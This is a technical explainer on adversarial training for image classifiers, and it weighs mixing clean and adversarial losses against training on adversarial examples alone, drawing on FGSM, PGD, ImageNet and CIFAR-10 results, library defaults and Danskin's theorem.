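# Mixing Clean and Adversarial Losses in Adversarial Training

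## Adversarial training and the worst-case problem it approximates

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes it as still the most effective practical way to make a deep network robust. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a score for each of several classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. Each training image has a correct label y, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) turns the scores into one number, which grows as the classifier puts less probability on that label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss on an unmodified example is the clean loss, L(x) for short.

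Ordinary training seeks parameters that minimize the average clean loss over the training set. The real aim is a low average loss on new inputs, and the training average is a good guide to that only if all examples, in training and in use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. An adversary who chooses inputs based on the model violates parts of this assumption.

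*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss, raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read such digits. On a photograph, a change about as large as the last bit of an 8-bit pixel value changed the output of GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time.

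An adversarial example is an input that lies very close to a natural input but that the model gets wrong. The perturbation budget ε limits how much the adversary may change the natural input, usually by capping the change to any single pixel. Under this limit, the perturbation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. On CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values.

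### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal of robust training into one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each example, the inner maximisation finds the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, which is the worst-case loss, L\*. E is the average over examples from the data distribution (in practice, over the training set), and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce that average. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s.

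The formula is attractive because a low enough worst-case loss on an example guarantees that no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that example, whatever method the attacker uses. But the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which nobody can routinely compute for deep networks.

For some simple models, the maximum has a formula. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026), for instance, analyses training on generalised linear models, where the inner problem has an explicit solution at every step. Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss is a non-concave function of the input, so the allowed region can contain many separate peaks, and a search can stop at one when another is higher.

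Exact methods are limited instead by computational complexity. Many networks use ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The yes-or-no version of the inner problem is whether any allowed input gives some wrong class a higher score than the right one. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that verification questions of this type are NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check but no known method finds one in polynomial time.

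Their argument encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause becomes a small subnetwork that computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three entries. This is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. A final unit adds these results, so its output equals the number of clauses only when the input satisfies all of them. A fast exact verifier would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

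*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes the complementary task, proving that every allowed input is safe, as coNP-complete even for ReLU networks four units wide. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

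These results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. They do not prove that verification must take exponential time, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) claims that 3-SAT itself does not. Still, the simplest exact approach treats each ReLU as either on or off, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases for n units. The Reluplex algorithm avoids many of those splits, and Katz and colleagues ran it on networks with 300 ReLUs each. Adversarial training would need an exact answer for every training image, and a new one each time the parameters changed.

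### The FGSM and PGD attacks

Practical methods instead use an attack, a procedure that returns an allowed input with a high loss. That input is the adversarial surrogate, and its loss is the attacked loss, L̂. Since the surrogate is only one of the allowed inputs, L̂ is a lower bound on L\*. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn that a model may optimise this tractable substitute rather than the true objective.

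The cheapest common attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues. It pretends that the loss is a straight slope near x. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the slope for each pixel, and on a straight slope the best move is to push every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Approximating the worst-case perturbation by treating the loss as linear around x takes only one gradient computation. But real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away.

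Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the bending by taking many small steps and measuring the slope again at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here η is the step size, and Π is a projection that returns any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. The name PGD is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to descending on its negative. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale, and started from a random point in the allowed set. PGD-10 takes ten steps, so it needs ten gradient computations per example before each weight update.

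PGD might stop at a peak in the loss that is not the highest one. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different peaks, but the losses there were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also allowed that isolated higher peaks could exist where gradient methods would struggle to find them, so the result supports PGD as a working approximation but does not bound the worst-case loss.

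### One training step

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the ordinary training loop. A single step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples from the training set.
2. Attack the current model to get a surrogate for each example, leaving θ alone.
3. Compute the loss on the surrogates and, in mixed training, on the clean examples as well.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, treating the surrogates as ordinary data, and update θ.

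The fourth step treats the surrogates as fixed, although a different θ would have produced different ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds a true maximum. Mądry and colleagues point out that neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but the attacked loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

The next training step makes new surrogates because an attack exploits the weaknesses of particular parameters, which the last update changed. Old surrogates can become much less effective. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 50.0% when seven-step PGD was aimed at it. When they aimed the same attack at a copy trained only on clean images, the robust network classified 86.0% of the resulting images correctly. A network would therefore soon learn little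 more from a fixed set of adversarial images made before training.

What the third step does with its two losses is the subject of this whole debate. The mixed loss is their weighted sum:

mixed loss = α L(x) + (1 − α) L̂

The clean weight α is the share of the loss given to clean data. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary training, and at α = 0 the model trains only on adversarial examples. (Many papers use α for the attack's step size instead.) Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this form with FGSM and set α to 0.5, an initial guess that worked well enough that they did not explore others. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still uses the even split, with 20-step PGD. Another notation, used in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025), adds λ times the clean loss to the adversarial loss. Apart from overall scale, this is equivalent to a clean weight of λ/(1 + λ). The stated purpose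 of the clean term in that paper is to preserve accuracy on natural images and stabilise training.

A batch can also mix clean and adversarial images without including both versions of any image. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) took batches of 32 photographs, replaced 16 with their adversarial versions and gave each of these 0.3 times the weight of a clean image, so the clean images carried about 0.77 of the total weight. They advised putting both kinds in the same batch because their network used batch normalisation, which rescales features with statistics computed over the training batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch.

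### A linear example

For example, suppose a linear classifier has two inputs, weights w = (2, −1), and labels y of +1 or −1. The margin is y(w · x), which is positive when the prediction is right, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). For the input x = (0.5, 0.2) with label +1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the clean loss is 0.371.

Now let ε = 0.1. The loss rises when the first coordinate falls or the second grows, so the sign of the gradient is (−1, +1) and FGSM moves the input to (0.4, 0.3). The margin there is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the attacked loss is 0.474. With a clean weight of 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.5 × 0.371 + 0.5 × 0.474 ≈ 0.423.

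In this case the attack is exact, so the attack gap, meaning the worst-case loss minus the attacked loss, is zero. Each input contributes to the margin separately, so the worst attack moves each one by the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total drop of 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The margins at the corners of the allowed square are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1, and every other allowed point has a margin between 0.5 and 1.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes to images do so much harm. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the margin drops by εmn, which can be large when n is in the thousands, even if ε is too small to see.

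The two losses also update the weights in different directions. Per unit of learning rate, the clean example adds (0.155, 0.062) to the weights and the surrogate adds (0.151, 0.113). Both increase the first weight by about the same amount. The surrogate moves the second weight, −1, towards zero nearly twice as fast, and a weight closer to zero reduces the effect of adversarial perturbations. The mixed loss averages the two updates.

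### Accuracy measures and four training objectives

Researchers usually report two accuracies for a trained model. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test examples it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. A stronger attack might cause more errors, so robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the true worst case.

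The standard test is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and was introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. The third, FAB, also has access to the model's internals. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking, where a model's gradients mislead an attack although harmful perturbations still exist. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget and lists the most robust as having 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best ordinary classifier in the comparison reaches 99.5% on clean images.

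Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. It counts only the examples for which a verifier can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the answer, so it never exceeds AutoAttack accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

There are four main ways to build a training objective from these parts. Mixed training minimises the mixed loss, with a clean weight between 0 and 1. Training on adversarial examples alone sets that weight to zero, as Mądry and colleagues did. The consistency approach keeps the clean loss and adds a penalty when the model's outputs on an example and its surrogate differ. Its best-known form is TRADES, which *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes as a way to align the two sets of scores. Certified training uses a computed upper bound on the loss that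 provably holds everywhere within the budget, and can mix this bound with the clean or attacked loss.

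## The case for mixing clean and adversarial examples

Mixed training is the oldest of the four objectives. The argument for it is that most inputs a deployed model handles have not been tampered with. If an attacker alters a share q of all inputs, the model's expected loss is (1 − q) times its average clean loss plus q times its average loss on altered inputs. This is the mixed loss with a clean weight of 1 − q. On this view, training on adversarial examples alone amounts to assuming that every input is attacked, or q = 1.

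Nobody knows q in advance, and the attacker can change it. Researchers who mix have chosen the weight by guesswork or trial, and have relied on two practical claims. The first is that adversarial examples act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training set, so adding them can improve accuracy on clean data. The second is that clean examples protect clean accuracy while the model learns to resist attacks. The first claim is a reason to add adversarial examples to ordinary training, but it does not by itself show that adversarial training needs clean examples.

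### Adversarial examples as a regulariser

Goodfellow and colleagues credit the idea of mixing to earlier work led by Christian Szegedy, which found that training on both clean and adversarial examples regularised a network somewhat. Extensive experiments were impractical then because each adversarial example required a slow optimisation. FGSM made them practical by generating adversarial examples much faster.

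They tested the mixed loss, with their untuned clean weight of 0.5, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The perturbation budget was a quarter of the pixel range. Their model was a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. It already used dropout, a regulariser that switches off random units during training. Adding the adversarial term cut the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes across the test set.

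A larger network gained more from mixed training. With 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, the network overfitted slightly under ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%. With mixed training, its error averaged 0.782% over five runs. The researchers also changed the rule for when to stop training, because the error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing. The 0.782% average was the best result reported for methods that don't use the layout of the pixels, but it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier result of 0.79%.

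The effect on robustness was much bigger. The error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network remained badly overconfident in its wrong answers, with an average confidence of 81.4%. The experiment compared mixed training only with ordinary training, not with training on adversarial examples alone, so it cannot show what the clean half of the loss contributed.

Why should adversarial examples regularise at all? For a linear classifier the answer is exact. The worst attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (in the earlier example, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3). The attacked loss is therefore

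L̂ = log(1 + exp(−(margin − ε‖w‖₁)))

This resembles L1 weight decay, a common regulariser that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Here, however, the penalty is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades once the classifier has a comfortable margin, while the effect of weight decay doesn't depend on the margin. In the earlier example, where the attacked margin was 0.5, increasing ‖w‖₁ while holding the clean margin fixed would initially raise the attacked loss by 0.038 per unit. At an attacked margin of 5, the rate would be only 0.0007.

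Goodfellow and colleagues saw this in practice on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, was too strong and kept training error above 5%. They also warned that the fading is not guaranteed. If a model is too weak to fit its training data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse.

Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations. Its average effect on a linear score is zero because helpful and harmful changes cancel. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with a random shift of +ε or −ε at each pixel, the network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples. With noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, it misclassified 90.4%. They describe adversarial training as a search for the hard cases among all the noisy versions of an image. The method also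 assumes that every point near a clean image has the same label as that image.

### What the gradient leaves out

The FGSM surrogate depends on the parameters, because the attack uses the model's own gradient. Writing it as x̂(θ), the chain rule gives the full derivative of the attacked loss:

dL̂/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (dx̂/dθ)ᵀ ∂L/∂x̂

The first term is the effect of changing the parameters while the surrogate stays fixed, and the second is the effect of the surrogate moving in response. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, and the sign function is flat except where it jumps, so dx̂/dθ is zero almost everywhere and the second term disappears. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on this objective does not account for how the adversary will react.

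In the linear example, FGSM raised the second input from 0.2 to 0.3 because the second weight was negative. A slightly different negative weight would give the same surrogate. If training pushes that weight above zero, the second input in the surrogate jumps from 0.3 to 0.1, but gradients computed before the sign change don't reflect this jump.

If the adversarial example is a true worst case, ignoring how the attack reacts to changes in the model does no harm under the conditions of Danskin's theorem. FGSM usually falls short of the worst case in a deep network, so ignoring the reaction could matter there. Goodfellow and colleagues tried attacks that react smoothly, such as adding a multiple of the gradient itself instead of its sign. These had a much weaker regularising effect, perhaps because such examples are easier for the model to handle.

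Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*. They call the missing quantity dx̂/dθ the implicit gradient. Their method, Fast-BAT, drops the sign operation and restores an approximation of this gradient. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it reached 45.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 41.9% for a standard one-step method. Clean accuracy fell from 82.4% to 80.0%, and an epoch took 61 seconds instead of 23. Fast-BAT changes the attack as well as the gradient, so the extra term may not account for all of the improvement in robustness.

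Neither method in that comparison used a clean loss. In mixed training, the omission affects only the adversarial part of the update, because clean images do not depend on the model's parameters.

### Mixing on ImageNet

MNIST is a small problem, and a regulariser that helps there need not help elsewhere. Kurakin and colleagues took mixed training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using a large image network called Inception v3. Their loss separates the number of adversarial images in a batch from the weight of each one:

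Loss = [ Σ L(clean images) + λ Σ L(adversarial images) ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

Here m is the batch size, k is the number of adversarial images, and λ is the weight of an adversarial image relative to a clean one.

With the settings m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, adversarial examples replace 16 of the 32 clean images in each batch, and each has a weight of 0.3. The clean images contribute 16 units of weight and the adversarial ones 16 × 0.3 = 4.8, so the adversarial share is 4.8/20.8, or about 23%, and the clean share is about 77%. The adversarial share of the gradient may be higher, since images with a higher loss tend to produce larger gradients.

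The attack took one step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The researchers avoided FGSM, which uses the true label, because of label leaking, in which a network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. They also drew a new perturbation budget ε for every adversarial image, because they had found that a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε. Each ε came from the positive half of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, cut off at 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. About one adversarial image in ten therefore had an ε below 1 and was almost clean.

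| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% |
| Inception v3, mixed | 77.6% | 73.9% |
| Deeper version, ordinary | 78.7% | 31.6% |
| Deeper version, mixed | 78.1% | 74.4% |

Mixed training lowered the standard network's clean accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and raised its accuracy against the one-step attack by 44.4 points. Making the network deeper recovered part of the lost clean accuracy. However, the robustness did not extend to multi-step attacks.

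The small drop in clean accuracy also contrasts with the MNIST result, where mixing reduced clean error. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that viewing adversarial training as a regulariser can explain both results. Models tend to overfit small datasets, so a regulariser helps. Networks trained on ImageNet typically have high training error, so regularising them further may raise that error by more than it narrows the gap between training and test error. They therefore recommend adversarial training when a model overfits or when security matters enough to justify a small loss of clean accuracy.

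They also offer some direct evidence for keeping clean images. Across a series of runs, clean accuracy fell as the number of adversarial images per batch rose, and it was lowest when batches contained no clean images. The timing of the clean data mattered less, and a head start on clean images did not replace including them throughout training. Training on clean images alone for up to the first 40,000 of roughly 150,000 steps changed final clean accuracy by no more than 0.2 points, while the longer delays in introducing adversarial images lowered accuracy against large perturbations by as much as 4 points.

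### Mixed-minibatch PGD

The obvious next step was to use a stronger attack. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, set out to apply the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet, but they found that they got better performance by not solving the min-max problem literally. They minimised an equal sum instead:

E[ L̂ ] + E[ L(x) ]

Here L̂ is the loss at the PGD surrogate. They called the method mixed-minibatch PGD. Apart from overall scale, the objective is the mixed loss with a clean weight of 0.5. They said they used it because it helps maintain good accuracy on clean examples.

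The clean term matters when training cannot reach a low worst-case loss, as on a hard dataset. If it could, the term would be redundant, because the unmodified image is one of the allowed inputs and the clean loss can therefore never exceed the worst-case loss. The min-max objective counts only the loss at the worst point, so it does not distinguish between two models with the same worst-case loss, even if one does far better on clean images. Adding the clean term gives that model a lower total loss. With enough weight on the clean term, a model with a lower clean loss can be preferred even if its attacked loss is somewhat higher.

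The main experiments make it hard to tell how much the clean term helped, because they compare mixed-minibatch PGD with ordinary training, earlier defences and the paper's own method, but not with training on PGD examples alone. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, mixed-minibatch PGD reached 96.9% accuracy on clean images and 44.4% under PGD attack. On ImageNet, its accuracy under the study's strongest attack was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the earlier one-step training. The paper's main proposal, an added penalty called adversarial logit pairing, raised this to 27.9%, but that robustness later collapsed under stronger attacks.

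The experiment also took a lot of compute. Kannan and colleagues estimate that the total training time is roughly the clean training time multiplied by the number of attack steps. Their ImageNet runs used 53 machines, three of them as spares, and took about six days.

### Three ways to build the mixture

A clean weight of 0.5 can describe quite different programs. There are three common implementations:

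- **Weighting both versions.** The program computes the loss on each image and on its surrogate, then takes a weighted sum.
- **Replacing part of the batch.** The program attacks some of the images and uses the others unmodified, so each image appears in one version only.
- **Sampling the budget.** The program draws ε at random for each image from a distribution that includes zero. An image with a budget of zero stays clean.

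The implementations differ most clearly in how much compute they use. We count one forward and backward pass on one image as one unit, so ordinary training uses one unit per image. The table lists the compute for the alternatives, assuming that the attack has K steps and that the program skips it when the perturbation budget is zero.

| Implementation | Cost per image | FGSM (K = 1) | PGD-10 (K = 10) |
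|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples alone | K + 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Both versions of every image | K + 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Half of the batch replaced | K/2 + 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Budget drawn evenly from zero and four positive values | 0.8K + 1 | 1.8 | 9 |

With PGD-10, adding a clean loss for every image takes only about 9% more compute than training on adversarial examples alone, because the attack accounts for most of it. Leaving half of the batch clean instead cuts compute almost in half. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* describes a hybrid that attacks only a selected part of the batch but computes the clean loss on all of it. There, the clean loss is also meant to stop the model from overfitting to the few attacked images.

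#### What each does to the gradient

When the loss includes both the clean and adversarial versions of each image, every image contributes a blend of two gradients. In the linear example, an even blend of the two updates is about (0.153, 0.088). When adversarial images replace some of the clean ones instead, each image contributes only one of the two updates, and the blending happens across images.

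If the program chooses the replaced images at random and weights all images equally, the two methods have the same average gradient for the same clean weight. (This assumes that the network does not use batch normalisation, which makes the output for an image depend on the rest of the batch.) But replacement is noisier. Let c and a be the clean and adversarial gradients for a randomly chosen image. For a batch of m images, replacement adds

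α(1 − α) · Var(c − a) / m

to the variance of the update. The added noise is small when the two gradients are similar, and it is largest, for a given difference between them, at an even split. Since replacement is about half as expensive with PGD-10, a developer could spend the saving on batches twice as large, which halves the total variance.

Neither method prevents the clean and adversarial gradients from pointing in different directions. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) describes the linear weighting of the two losses as widely used, and measures the conflict as one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. In the linear example, the cosine is about 0.97, so the conflict is slight. In a deep network, it can be large enough that each term in the sum cancels some of the other's progress.

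#### Random budgets

Sampling the budget gives the same average gradient as replacement if the only choices are zero and the maximum. With values in between, the model also trains on weaker attacks, so a single clean weight no longer describes the mixture.

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, compared sampling attack budgets uniformly with using a fixed budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Uniform sampling raised clean accuracy from 84.1% to 87.6%. Accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 43.1% to 39.2% at the full 8/255 but rose from 65.7% to 67.0% at 4/255. These changes match the shift of some training from the largest attacks to smaller ones.

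Their own method draws a budget of zero more often than any other budget and gives the network the budget as an extra input. With four positive budgets, for example, giving zero four times the weight of each makes half of the draws clean. When the researchers fixed the extra input at 8/255 for every test image, so that it did not depend on the actual attack, the network reached 87.4% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy under the full attack. Both figures were higher than with fixed-budget training. The extra layers may explain some of the gain, although they add only 4.6% to the number of parameters.

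*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) chooses the budgets deliberately. It attacks every image at the maximum budget, then keeps the attacked version for the half of the images with the largest tangential component and uses the clean version for the rest. The tangential component is the part of the perturbation that runs along the surface on which the data lie. This method avoids generating a second set of attacks at intermediate budgets, but it saves no computation over training on adversarial examples alone, because it still attacks every image.

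Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, varied the number of attack steps instead of the budget. Their training began with clean images and moved to increasingly strong attacks, but the network lost its robustness to weaker ones. On SVHN, accuracy against six-step PGD fell from nearly 100% to below 10% as the curriculum advanced. To remedy this, they filled each batch with equal shares of examples from every attack strength used so far, including zero steps (clean images). When the curriculum reaches seven steps, the clean loss therefore has a weight of one-eighth.

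The full method lowered clean accuracy by about 5 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 1.5 points on SVHN, and Cai and colleagues credit the clean images for keeping these drops small. But they reported no test that isolated the effect of the clean images, and the method also rounded the pixel values of every input. Without that rounding, the curriculum and mixed batches together gave almost no protection against attacks stronger than those used in training.

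### How software defines the ratio

Software libraries have turned these choices into default settings, and the same number can mean different things. CleverHans, an early library of attacks and defences, defines its adversarial training loss as the average of the loss on legitimate inputs and the loss on adversarial ones, which is a clean weight of 0.5 (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*).

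The general-purpose trainer in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox replaces a proportion of the images in each batch with adversarial counterparts. The `ratio` setting controls this proportion, according to the *art.defences.trainer* documentation. Its default is 0.5, and a value of 1 means adversarial examples only, so the clean weight is α = 1 − ratio. The toolbox has separate trainers for the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues and for TRADES. Its latest release listed on pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page is version 1.20.1, from July 2025.

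MindArmour, a library for the MindSpore framework, takes a similar approach. In MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.defenses.adversarial_defense*, `replace_ratio` also defaults to 0.5, and the code picks the images to replace at random. If the user supplies several attacks, MindArmour divides those images among them, whereas the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox switches attacks with each batch.

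Neither trainer has an equivalent of λ, the separate weight that Kurakin and colleagues gave to adversarial images. Setting the ratio to 0.5 copies their half-and-half batches but gives adversarial examples 50% of the loss weight, more than twice the original 23%. A ratio of 0.23 would roughly match the original weight, but only about 7 of the 32 images in a batch would be adversarial instead of 16.

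## The case for training on adversarial examples alone

Mądry and colleagues set the clean weight to zero, which removes the need to choose a ratio. Their argument does not depend on how often attacks occur. The clean loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, so a model whose worst-case loss is near zero is accurate on clean images as well as robust, and training needs no separate clean term.

A cross-entropy loss below log 2, about 0.693, means that the model gives the correct class a probability above one half, so that class has the highest score. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.693, the model classifies every allowed version of the image correctly, including the clean one. If the worst-case loss averages ρ over a set of images, at most a fraction ρ/0.693 of them can have a worst-case loss of 0.693 or more. An average of 0.07 would limit both the share of images open to attack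 and the clean error to about 10%.

A high worst-case loss does not prove that an attack can succeed. Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, compares two sets of class probabilities for a picture of a dog. If the model gives "dog" 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, it is wrong and the loss is 0.71. If it gives "dog" 0.26 and three other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, it is right but the loss is 1.35. A search for the highest loss would return the second case and miss the error.

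The argument also assumes that training can make the worst-case loss low. This requires an attack that comes close to the maximum loss and a network that can fit the attacked images.

### The evidence in 2017

The main evidence on the attack comes from the experiment that ran PGD 100,000 times per image. The runs ended at many separate peaks with similar losses. Mądry and colleagues found that these peaks were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set. Along the line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The researchers compared robustness against gradient-based attacks to cryptography, which defines security against attackers with limited computing power.

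On MNIST, they trained with 40 PGD steps and a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly, and 93.2% under a single 40-step run of PGD. Under their strongest attack, with 100 steps and 20 random starts, accuracy was 89.3%. The network therefore classified nearly 4% of the images correctly under the single run but not under the strongest attack, even though the losses at the peaks were similar.

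MNIST may also be unusually easy to defend. The researchers found that the first layer of the trained network used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these just compared pixels with a threshold. Thresholding removes small perturbations from MNIST images because most of their pixels are close to black or white, but it doesn't work for colour photographs.

For CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with one ten times as wide:

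| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Training on FGSM examples alone gave no protection against PGD. Both FGSM-trained networks classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, a sign of label leaking. The case for dropping the clean term therefore depends on using a strong attack.

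The effect of adversarial training also depends on network size. Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and its accuracy under PGD by 2.1. On MNIST, very small networks trained against PGD learned to predict the same class for every image, although networks of that size could learn to classify clean images accurately when trained on clean images alone.

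An accuracy of 45.8% was a strong result in 2017, but Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory". The best models in Bunzel's comparison have since far surpassed that accuracy.

### Danskin's theorem

Training also needs a direction in which to change the parameters. For a single example, let S be the set of allowed perturbations and let φ be the worst-case loss as a function of the parameters:

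φ(θ) = max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Finding the gradient of φ seems to require differentiating through a maximisation. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, avoids this under two conditions:

- The set S is compact, meaning closed and bounded. A per-pixel budget ensures this.
- For every fixed perturbation, the loss is differentiable in θ, and its gradient changes continuously as θ and δ change.

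Then φ has a slope in every direction h, even where it has a kink:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ ∈ S\*(θ) of h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here S\*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the maximum. If there is only one, δ\*, then φ is differentiable at θ and

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y)

Adversarial training uses this formula when it treats the surrogate as ordinary data. If δ\* stays fixed while θ varies, the loss at δ\* never rises above φ, and it equals φ at the current parameters. The formula works because two smooth curves that touch without crossing have the same slope where they touch.

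The linear example with weights (2, −1) meets the conditions. Its worst-case margin is 0.5w₁ + 0.2w₂ − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|), whose derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 0.4 and 0.3 at these weights. These are the coordinates of the FGSM surrogate, so the update computed from the surrogate followed the true gradient of the worst-case loss.

Deep networks do not fully meet the theorem's conditions. Mądry and colleagues regard the kinks that ReLUs create as harmless, because they take up no volume in parameter space and training should never land exactly on one.

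PGD also finds only local peaks of the loss. They therefore imagine an adversary confined to a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point. The theorem applies to that adversary, and a small step lowers the loss at the example PGD found, though the loss may still rise elsewhere in the full allowed set. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" when the attack is inexact, but reports that training works well in practice against the type of perturbation it uses.

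A poor surrogate can even stop training. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes how a suboptimal solution to the inner problem can produce a gradient of zero. For example, suppose the loss is max(0, θx′), θ = 1, and the adversary can choose any x′ between −1 and 1. The loss is highest at x′ = 1, where its gradient with respect to θ is 1. At x′ = −1, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so θ would not change even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

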